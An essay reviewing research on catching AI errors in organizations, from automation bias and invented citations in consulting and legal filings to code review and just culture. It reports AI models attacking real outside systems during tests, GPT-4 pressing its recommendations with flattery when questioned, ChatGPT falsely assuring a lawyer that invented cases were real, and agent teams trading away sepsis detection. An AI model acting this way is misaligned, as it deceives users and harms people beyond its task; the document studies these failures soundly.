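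Longer training does not reliably protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

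In the trial, doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Only half of their cases contained planted errors, so the effect in those cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may still have helped somewhat. But many doctors missed the planted errors even though they had learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

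## Are AI errors found before they do harm?

Error management can't start until somebody notices an error, which makes detection the hardest test of the strategy. The researchers in the Pakistani trial knew which recommendations were wrong, but nobody has that information in ordinary work. Recent studies suggest that people miss many AI errors. In the best-known public cases, an outsider found the errors weeks or months after publication.

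### Latent failures

James Reason contrasted latent failures with active ones, the mistakes that lead directly to harm. *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a page from AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality, gives the example of a nurse who programs an infusion pump wrongly. The nurse's mistake is the active failure, and the latent failure may be the hospital's use of several kinds of pump, which makes such mistakes more likely.

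Reason later compared an organization's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Harm gets through only when holes in all the slices line up. In the consultant's case, she should catch errors through her knowledge of the field, but she doesn't know the literature. Her colleague reviews the draft only for style, and the hospital doesn't scrutinize the report closely because it trusts the firm. These holes do no damage as long as the model supplies real studies. When it invents one, the firm has two latent failures of its own to find, the consultant's unfamiliarity with the literature and the style-only review. Correcting the report removes the invented study from the hospital's files but leaves the review limited to style.

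A test of a model can contain a latent failure too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems. The models were told that everything was a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The connection did no harm until a model began attacking what it could reach.

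Organizational researchers Rangaraj Ramanujam and Paul Goodman made latent errors countable by defining them as uncorrected deviations from procedures and policies that have had no direct bad consequence but could contribute to one. Every organization has some, so researchers can study them before anything goes wrong instead of working backward from a disaster. The definition also includes steps skipped on purpose, which are violations rather than errors.

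Ramanujam (2003), in *The effects of discontinuous change on latent errors in organizations*, counted such deviations using a financial institution's internal audits. They increased with discontinuous change, an abrupt break with the way people had worked, and the size of the increase varied with how risky the work was. Replacing the model that a whole firm uses is arguably such a change, and it happens several times a year. Suncor's staff had a similar problem when they carried old procedures over to a new technology.

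The study applies less well to errors that no procedure covers. If the consulting firm never told its staff to open the references they cite, the consultant can follow every rule and still deliver work that cites an invented study. A compliance audit would find nothing wrong, so the firm also has to check a sample of its work against the facts.

It is also unclear how many latent failures ever cause harm. *What is an error?*, an older review of medical research, found no studies that directly examined how errors relate to patient harm.

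### How many undetected errors are in place

The harm from missed errors depends partly on how many slip through. The number still sitting in a firm's files also depends on how long they stay there:

undetected errors = errors missed per week × average weeks to discovery

When things enter and leave at a steady rate, the average number inside equals the rate of entry multiplied by the average stay. If 40 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays half an hour, the shop has 20 customers inside on average. Similarly, if a firm misses 40 AI errors a week and people discover them after 26 weeks on average, the firm has an average of 1,040 undiscovered errors at any time.

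| Illustrative case | Errors missed per week | Average weeks to discovery | Undetected errors in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 26 | 1,040 |
| Half as many missed | 20 | 26 | 520 |
| Faster discovery | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Both | 20 | 4 | 80 |

Cutting the delay to four weeks removes 880 of the 1,040 errors without making the model or its users more accurate. To get down to 160 without finding errors sooner, the firm would have to cut the number it misses to about six a week. This is a good argument for error management if the firm can shorten the delay.

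The formula assumes that somebody finds every error eventually. If nobody ever finds four of each week's 40 errors, the number of undiscovered errors grows by 208 a year and never levels off. The firm also can't work out the true average delay from the errors it has found, because those that have been there longest may still be undiscovered. The average will therefore look shorter than it is.

An agent can do a lot of damage in much less than a week. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore includes detection delay among the measures it proposes for agents that work through many steps, along with the number of later events a single error influences. It might make sense to measure the delay in minutes, or in the number of steps the agent takes before somebody notices the error.

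### How well people catch AI errors

Most organizations rely on people to find the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 working agent systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. But people don't always check. Axios describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

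In a survey by the research company GWI, 56% of British business leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that 26% had lost money because of inaccurate output. The survey can't count decisions based on errors that nobody has discovered.

When people do look at an AI's output, automation bias can make them miss problems in it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two forms: errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The consultant makes an error of commission when she pastes in the invented study. She would make an error of omission if she left out an important trial because the model didn't mention it. Her colleague can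 catch the invented study by looking up the reference, but that check won't reveal the missing trial.

Two recent experiments found fairly low rates of commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the general public each made an identification before seeing an AI's advice. Members of the public switched from their own answer to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time, and cadets did so 3.9% of the time.

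In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumor cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice from an AI led them to abandon a correct judgment. Because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, the experts must have followed more than 7% of its wrong advice. Correct advice led them to change a wrong judgment to a correct one in only 29 assessments. Time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

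The participants in both experiments formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide first is a known way to reduce overreliance. The consultant asked for five studies because she had none in mind, so she had nothing to compare the answer with. The rates in these experiments were low, but they would probably be higher in her kind of work.

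*EduPanel* (2026) comes closer to measuring detection. Experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught more of the false positives (51%) than of the false negatives (40%), as one would expect if omissions are harder to see.

Suppose a reviewer at the consulting firm did equally well on 1,000 references, 40 of them invented, without looking any up. He would catch about 18 of the invented ones and suspect 96 real ones. More than four in five of his suspicions would be wrong, and after a few weeks he might stop checking them.

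Effort also affects whether people correct AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did a labeling task with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favorable attitude toward AI also corrected less. Training may improve these habits somewhat, but a button that opens each reference in a medical database would probably help more than another reminder to be careful.

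### When errors become rare

Better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch by making them rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports studies that had people look for targets in images and varied how many of the images contained one. People missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. When 10% of the images contained a target, participants in one study missed more than half of the targets.

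Combining several people's answers usually reduced the misses, but not in that condition. If each person misses more than half the targets, a majority vote misses even more. For example, if three people each miss 55% independently, the majority misses 57%. If one person's objection were enough to trigger a closer look, the three would miss only 17%, but they would raise more false alarms. A firm with several reviewers should therefore let any one of them hold back a reference.

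At a rate of 4%, invented references are rarer than the targets in that study. But finding a target in an image depends on noticing it, while a reviewer who opens every reference doesn't have to notice anything odd. The finding probably applies best to people who skim, though rarity could still lead a careful reviewer to stop checking.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that each satisfactory answer raises people's trust in AI a little, and that severe failures are too rare to bring it back down. They call the result "calibration debt". They offer this as a perspective and don't measure how fast the debt grows. They suggest that people who make high-stakes decisions with AI should justify those decisions in their own words, which at least forces them to think about the evidence.

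A firm could also borrow a method from airport security, where software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images. The firm could add a few invented references to internal drafts and measure how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers would also encounter errors more often. The firm would need a reliable way to remove the invented references afterward.

### When the model argues back

The consultant might try to verify the fifth study by asking the model whether it is real. An experiment at Boston Consulting Group suggests this is a poor check. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that researchers followed 72 consultants as they used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts, many of which asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions.

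When consultants questioned a recommendation from GPT-4, the model first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges brought a wider mix of arguments and reassurance. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that there were 244 consultants. The 72 consultants may be those who tried to check the model's output. If so, only about 30% tried to check it, which would be as worrying as the model's replies.

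Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, fairly objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer. A model that defends a reasonable choice of brand is not necessarily defending an error, and newer models may behave differently. They could also err in the opposite direction. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, might well have agreed with a consultant who doubted a real study. In both cases, the model's reply depends on how it responds to pressure, so it is weak evidence of whether the study exists.

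### Outsiders who found invented references

The consultant's predicament closely resembles Deloitte's in Australia. According to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the firm in December 2024 to review a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers, and the report came out on July 4, 2025.

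Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors in Deloitte's report. It credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university, with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He alerted the media (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August, about seven weeks after the report was published, and the department put a corrected version online on October 3, 13 weeks after publication.

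Deloitte deleted 14 of the 141 references in its report, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, write that a dozen of the deleted references cited two nonexistent works by Crawford, and two more cited a nonexistent report by a Swedish professor. Looking up three titles would therefore have exposed all 14. Deloitte's report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment and misspelled the judge's name.

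An unnamed source told Tadros and Karp that Deloitte's internal review linked the problems to human error. That fits the view that the error lies in accepting a false output, but it also makes the tool look better. Deloitte repaid the final installment of its fee and said the problems did not affect the findings or recommendations. Rudge disagreed because he thought an AI had done the core analysis.

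It is hard to tell whether the false references harmed any jobseekers. They harmed Deloitte only after somebody found them. A firm that thinks mainly of its own losses may therefore have little reason to search its old reports for errors, although its clients would benefit if it did.

The errors in an EY Canada study took longer to find. The firm released the 44-page study of fraud in loyalty programs in late 2025. On May 14, 2026, roughly half a year later, the company GPTZero reported that 16 of the study's 27 sources were defective. These included invented sources, misattributed sources and broken links, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*. EY then removed the study, as Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) reports. EY said it had not produced the study for a client.

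The EY study credited two partners and a senior manager. *Organizational Errors*, by Carroll, Goodman and colleagues, uses the term "organizational errors" for deviations from an organization's rules that involve several of its members. The study seems to fit this definition, since EY's public commitment to accuracy suggests that it broke the firm's own standards. Each of the three people credited may have assumed that one of the others had opened the links.

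GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text, so it profits from finding such cases. This is a reason to doubt its estimate that AI wrote 72% of the study, but anyone can test whether a link works. GPTZero also flagged invented citations in four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026, according to the OECD's AI-written summary, *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). If the oldest report contained its invented citations from the start, they stayed online for at least a year and a half.

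Expert review does not reliably catch invented references. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, describes a report of more than 100 hallucinated citations in accepted NeurIPS papers. The reviewers were experts in AI, but reviewers usually judge a paper's argument and don't open every reference.

All these errors became public because an outsider had the knowledge or the motive to look. Errors that firms caught quietly themselves, or that nobody has found, don't appear in the news, so these cases don't show how long discovery usually takes. They do show that it can take several months, even for references that anyone could have checked online. A firm that gets a better checker could also run it on its old reports, to find such errors before somebody else does.

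### Code that fewer people read

Programmers have one of the most established systems for catching errors. Before a change becomes part of a program, its author submits it as a "pull request", and a colleague normally reviews it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to code review at a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. It analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

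The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. He and colleagues point out that this is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company may still have added latent failures, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault in it. If people check changes less, they may notice a smaller share of the faults.

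| Illustrative case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes added | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Changes with a serious fault | 20 (2%) | 124 (4%) |
| Faults noticed and reverted | 10 | 31 |
| Share of changes reverted | 1% | 1% |
| Faults nobody has noticed | 10 | 93 |

In this invented example, the fault rate doubles and the share of faults that people notice halves, so the revert rate stays the same, but the number of unnoticed faults grows more than ninefold. The data don't show that this happened at the company, but an unchanged revert rate can't rule it out.

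Rapid growth in output also pushes the revert rate down, because some of this month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes, while the total includes all the new ones. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they could search only for fixes by the same author within 7 or 14 days of each change, so they would miss a security hole that nobody exploited for a year.

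Changes that the company labeled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received slightly more comments. The decline in human review therefore affected all code. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a gap in review rates in a larger collection of 54,000 to 162,000 pull requests per quarter. People continued to review about 80% of changes without traces of AI, but the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. For both kinds, human comments per line of code fell to roughly half their early-2024 level.

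Fewer comments could partly mean that the code has improved. But a consulting firm whose staff produce three times as many reports with AI would have the same problem as the software company. Each report would get less attention unless the firm added reviewers or automatic checks.

### AI that checks AI

An obvious response is to have a second AI do the checking. Woollacott reports that British business leaders already do this, although they know that AI makes mistakes. Only 1% of the programmers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had no experience with AI review. The interviews suggest that programmers turn to it because they already have too much to review, but the results don't support the idea that it solves this problem.

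How much a second checker helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If each checker misses a share m of the errors, and c is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, both miss 4% of the errors when their misses are unrelated (correlation c = 0), 12% when c = 0.5, and 20% when they always miss the same ones. Two models that learned the same misconception from similar training texts could have a high correlation. A database of published studies is a more useful second check on references than another chatbot because its information comes from a different source.

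*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that AI checkers work best alongside people, because a model's errors are mostly unrelated to human tiredness and inattention. The danger is greatest when people defer to the AI, because they then repeat its errors. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the correlation between human and AI errors.

Repeating a check with the same system can work almost as well as adding independent checkers. Three runs of Masimov and colleagues' cardiology system caught 71–80% of the known hallucinations, compared with about 74–80% if each run had missed errors independently. However, the known hallucinations were only those that the system itself had flagged at some point, so the count leaves out any that all its runs miss.

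AI can also help by directing human reviewers to doubtful outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. The second system presumably gave better signals about which answers needed checking. A firm that compares models only by accuracy would miss this difference.

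Teams of agents add another problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine agents, all using the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that reads hospital records and decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

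The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but small for two less capable models.

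Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Each coder worked on its own part. The teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it.

Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even in versions that instructed them to consider the safety of the whole system. The best single measure was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it change anyone's code. A safety document from the project manager also helped, and the two measures together worked best.

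| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught | Share of the gain explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 (not significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Document and safety lead | 32 | 62% |

The figures are averages across five models. The last column suggests that the safety lead helped mainly by getting somebody to test the whole program and act on the result. The document hardly affected testing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious when they wrote their own parts.

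The evidence is weaker for the second programming task, which involved a program that recommends news articles. The gap there was only 3 to 17 percentage points, and differences in testing and fixing explained less of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and another Claude model judged the agents' actions from the records. The agents also faced a conflict between safety and cost, which is different from failing to notice a false statement.

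Still, the consulting firm could easily recreate the same problem. One agent might search for studies, another summarize them and a third write the report, each treating the others' work as finished. The hospital report had that weakness even without agents, because the colleague was responsible only for its style. Naming one agent or person to check the references in the finished report, with the authority to stop its release, would address this. A person in that role would need enough time to check the references, which the reviewers at the software company evidently did not have.

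## Does tolerance make people careless, and does punishment make them careful?

If a firm forgives errors, its staff may try less hard to avoid them. AI strengthens this objection to error management. When consultants did their own research, a careless one usually produced a thin report. Now that a model can do the searching and writing, most of the remaining work is checking. A consultant who skips it saves an hour and can still deliver a report that looks just as good, while the hospital bears most of the risk.

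### When checking is worth the trouble

Suppose the consultant cares only about what happens to her. Opening a reference is then worthwhile only if

p × q × F > c

Here p is the chance that the reference is false, q is the chance that somebody traces a false reference back to her, F is how much trouble that would cause her, and c is the effort of opening the reference. If p is 4% and q is 10%, she checks only if F is more than 250 times c. If a check takes three minutes, F has to be more than 12 hours' worth of trouble. A firm that treats errors as unimportant brings F close to zero, so she never checks.

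A better model also weakens the motive. If p falls to 1%, F has to be four times as large to have the same effect. But the firm can strengthen the motive without harsher penalties. Spot checks that raised q from 10% to 50% would have the same effect as making the penalty five times as large, and a button that opens each reference would reduce c. Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

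The formula overstates the danger because most people also care about their clients and their work. At the French insurer MAIF, for example, researchers thought that employees' commitment kept the right to error from making them careless.

### Forgiving the error but insisting on the check

Advocates of error management reply that a firm can be strict about checking and still be lenient with people who make mistakes. If they are right, tolerance should help when people also handle errors actively, and may do harm when they don't.

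Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, come close to testing this. They surveyed 1,033 nurses on 78 units in ten American hospitals. Nurses rated "safety organizing", which includes discussing errors and how to learn from them, and said whether their manager was fair and had integrity. The researchers counted the medication errors reported over the next six months.

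Each additional point for safety organizing on a seven-point scale was associated with about 29% fewer reported errors, and each additional point for trust in the manager with about 22% more. The association with trust depended on the level of safety organizing. By the study's coefficients, an extra point of trust was associated with roughly 50% more reported errors on units where safety organizing was weak, and with almost no difference where it was strong.

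One would expect this pattern if a kind manager makes people careless unless they also work on their errors. But nurses who trust their manager may simply report more errors, as Amy Edmondson found. Vogus and Sutcliffe doubt that reports mainly reflect openness, because managers of units with more reported errors also rated their units as less safe. Still, earlier research found that such reporting systems captured only 5–15% of medication errors, so openness could explain some of the difference. Trusting a manager to be fair also differs from expecting the manager to forgive everything.

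In a second study, which measured checking itself, Flynn and four colleagues (2012) surveyed 686 nurses on 82 units in 14 American hospitals. According to a research brief from Campaign for Action (2016), nurses in more supportive environments did more to intercept errors, and fewer medication errors went uncaught on units where nurses did more of this. The link between support and checking is contrary to the objection, but a supportive hospital may also give nurses more time to check.

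### Learning cultures with more errors

Other studies are less favorable. *Active learning* (Katz-Navon, Naveh and Stern, 2009) studied 123 resident physicians on 25 hospital wards. Some wards had a strong "active learning climate", which encouraged residents to ask questions, explore and experiment. The researchers note that this helps people learn but also gives them more chances to make errors.

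On wards with a weak learning climate, residents made fewer errors when safety had a higher priority. On wards with a strong learning climate, they made the fewest errors when safety had a medium priority, and more when its priority was low or high. Perhaps residents struggled when they were strongly urged both to experiment and to avoid all risk. But the study covered only 25 wards, so a few unusual ones could have produced this pattern. Katz-Navon and colleagues also found that managers' own safety practices reduced the errors associated with a learning climate.

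*Treatment Errors in Healthcare*, an earlier study by the same three researchers, covered 21 units in one hospital and 15 in another. Suitable procedures and clear, frequent safety information were associated with fewer treatment errors only where managers practiced safety themselves. A consulting firm's rule that staff must open cited references will probably do little if the partners send out unchecked AI text.

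*Effects of learning climate and registered nurse staffing on medication errors* (Chang and Mark, 2011) examined 279 nursing units in 146 hospitals. Among units with a poor learning climate, those with a smaller share of registered nurses reported more medication errors. This does not support the idea that a poor learning climate keeps people careful, at least where qualified staff are scarce.

Safety culture is not always linked to fewer errors. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors*, a study of Swedish pharmacies, found that neither safety climate nor teamwork climate significantly predicted errors after accounting for the number of prescriptions, staff and other factors. But a systematic review, *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, found that four of six studies linked positive safety attitudes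 with fewer medication errors.

None of these studies involved AI, and a learning climate is broader than an error-management culture. The finding about residents should apply best to firms that urge staff to experiment with AI, since new uses bring new kinds of error. Such a firm could confine experiments to internal drafts. The studies are less informative about routine checking, because a nurse who skips a check usually still does most of the work, while the consultant may be skipping nearly all of her work.

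### A skipped check

Suppose the firm requires consultants to open every reference and confirm that it supports the claim. The consultant has 20 references, each check takes ten minutes, and the report is due in an hour. She checks six and sends the report, and one of the 14 she didn't check is invented.

Skipping the checks was a violation, and accepting the invented study was an error. If she had forgotten the checks, both would have been errors. But the firm can't determine from these labels how to treat her.

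"Just culture" is an attempt to answer that question. James Reason used the term for an organization in which people feel safe reporting errors but know which behavior is acceptable and which is not. A widely used version, which David Marx developed for health care, distinguishes honest errors, risky habits and recklessness. People with risky habits either no longer see the danger or believe it is justified, while reckless people consciously ignore a serious risk.

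| What the consultant did | Category | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Opened all 20 references but mistook a similar study for the one cited | Honest error | Support her and improve the check |
| Stopped opening references months ago because they had always been real | Risky habit | Coach her and find out why the habit formed |
| Saw the model invent two references that morning and sent the others unchecked | Recklessness | Discipline her |

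The case with the deadline doesn't fit neatly into any row. She knew she was breaking the rule, which suggests recklessness, but the full check would have taken three hours and 20 minutes. Reason recommends a "substitution test", in which the firm considers whether a similarly trained colleague would have done the same under the same conditions. If so, blaming her makes little sense, and the firm should look at the deadline. But where everybody skips the check, everybody passes the test, including people who had plenty of time.

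Hindsight makes the judgment harder. If each reference has a 4% chance of being invented, there is about a 44% chance that at least one of the 14 unchecked references is invented. More than half of the consultants who skipped the same checks would therefore have sent out a report with no invented references. A firm that acts on skipped checks only when a false reference turns up is partly punishing bad luck. It should treat them the same way whether or not one turns up.

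Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and the author of *Just Culture*, thinks who draws the line matters more than where it is. Somebody has to decide what the consultant knew and whether the risk was serious, so the categories are less objective than they sound. If the partner who set the deadline decides, the consultant has reason to expect unfair treatment. Dekker prefers to ask who was hurt, what they need, and who should provide it. These questions turn the firm's attention to the hospital sooner than an argument about categories would, although they don't settle whether to discipline the consultant.

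Better models will make it harder to decide when skipping checks is acceptable. At an error rate of 0.1%, skipping the same 14 checks would carry a risk of only about 1.4%, which might be acceptable in an internal memo but not in advice on heart patients. The Korean lawyer 정 suggests checking everything in documents that leave the firm and only a sample in internal ones. He also warns against approving documents without really checking them, because the appearance of a review makes the breach of duty more obvious.

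### Penalties for invented citations

Being strict does not necessarily reduce errors. *Increased attending supervision may not reduce medical errors* (Bejaimal and Daud, 2018) reports a randomized trial in which closer supervision of trainee doctors by senior physicians did not reduce medical errors, and interns spoke less during rounds. However, the trial tested supervision, not punishment. The largest public record of punishment for AI errors comes from the courts. These penalties fall on the people who relied on the output, whereas the EU's accuracy rules apply to AI systems.

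In the first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in New York filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It answered that they were and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis, but he didn't look. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that assumption naive.

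Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It contained 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 23, 2026, it contained 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

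People without a lawyer accounted for about 60% of the American cases by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They often don't know that AI can invent cases, as *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out, so a penalty they have never heard of can't deter them. Lawyers are a better comparison for the consultant. In the database, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12.

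It is tempting to conclude that punishment doesn't work, but a count of known cases can mislead for the same reason as a firm's count of error reports:

known cases = filings made with AI × share with invented citations × share somebody notices × share that courts write about

Suppose punishment halved the share of AI-assisted filings that contained invented citations. The number of known cases would still triple if lawyers used AI three times as often and courts and opponents noticed twice as large a share of the invented citations. Both use and detection have grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opponents now know what to look for and have software that checks citations. Charlotin started the database only in April 2025, so it may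 also be missing more of the early cases.

The quarterly count has recently fallen. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, though the latest figures may rise as more decisions are added. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, not fear of punishment. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which citation hallucinations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. The newest model it names is GPT-5.1, which several newer ones have since replaced. Lawyers may also be making subtler errors, which the legal writer Bryan Garner notes are much harder to spot than a wholly invented case.

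So neither the earlier rise nor the recent fall shows how well punishment works. A better test would compare courts that adopted strict penalties with similar courts that didn't, checking random samples of filings from both groups in the same way.

Judges have made sanctions harsher without waiting for such a test. They began with warnings and fines, then in some cases removed lawyers from the case, made them show the sanctions order to clients or referred them to disciplinary authorities, according to EDRM's *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context* (2026). Florida's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer for two years in a case that included hallucinated citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that courts increased sanctions because lighter ones had not deterred people, but it also describes sanctions as uneven and as leaving the underlying causes in place.

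Severe penalties are still the exception. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, or about 20%. Among the 158 cases with a significant dollar figure, the median was $3,000, though one case reached $110,204.

Some lawyers keep filing false citations after being caught. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a case in which more than half of the invented citations came after the lawyer knew about the problem. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a lawyer from a case after three filings with fictitious or inaccurate citations, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

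A penalty can also help people learn. One judge ordered a lawyer to pay $4,000 and told another lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a "lesson", according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). The second order is much closer to error management than the first.

### Admitting the error or denying it

Judges often say that a lawyer's conduct after the error influenced the penalty. Most examples in this table come from Vaquill's two guides to sanctions.

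| Case | What the lawyers did after the error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Made false and misleading statements to the court | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill*, 2023 | Found the problem, didn't tell the court and blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, 2025 | The lawyer who used AI was honest about it | $3,000 and removal from the case |
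| *Fletcher v. Experian*, 2026 | Did not fully accept responsibility | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, 2026 | Repeatedly denied using AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

The candid lawyer in *Wadsworth* was fined more than the evasive one in *Fletcher*, so the fines alone don't show that judges punish honest lawyers less. The cases also differed in other ways, including the number of invented citations. But the judges in *Fletcher* wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming, and the judges in *Lnu* wrote that disclosure and an apology might have led to a lighter penalty there too.

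A broader comparison by the legal analyst Adam Feldman (2026) points the same way. Serious consequences were much less common when lawyers admitted the error promptly, and more common when they misled the court or blamed others. Small errors may be easier to admit, which could explain part of the difference. Nearly all the most serious incidents led to serious consequences regardless of how the lawyer responded.

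A correction has to fix the whole error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which lawyers admitted, the day after the other side complained, that they had used AI without checking its citations. Their corrected brief removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A court in Oregon called a similar correction a coverup. The consultant would be doing the same if she deleted the fifth study but left the conclusion that relied on it.

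A firm can copy the courts by punishing concealment more severely than the error itself. This should reduce the fear that keeps people from reporting, but it works less well where hidden errors are unlikely to be found. A lawyer has an opponent who is paid to find mistakes and a judge who can demand an explanation. The consultant has neither, so without spot checks q is much lower in her office than in court.

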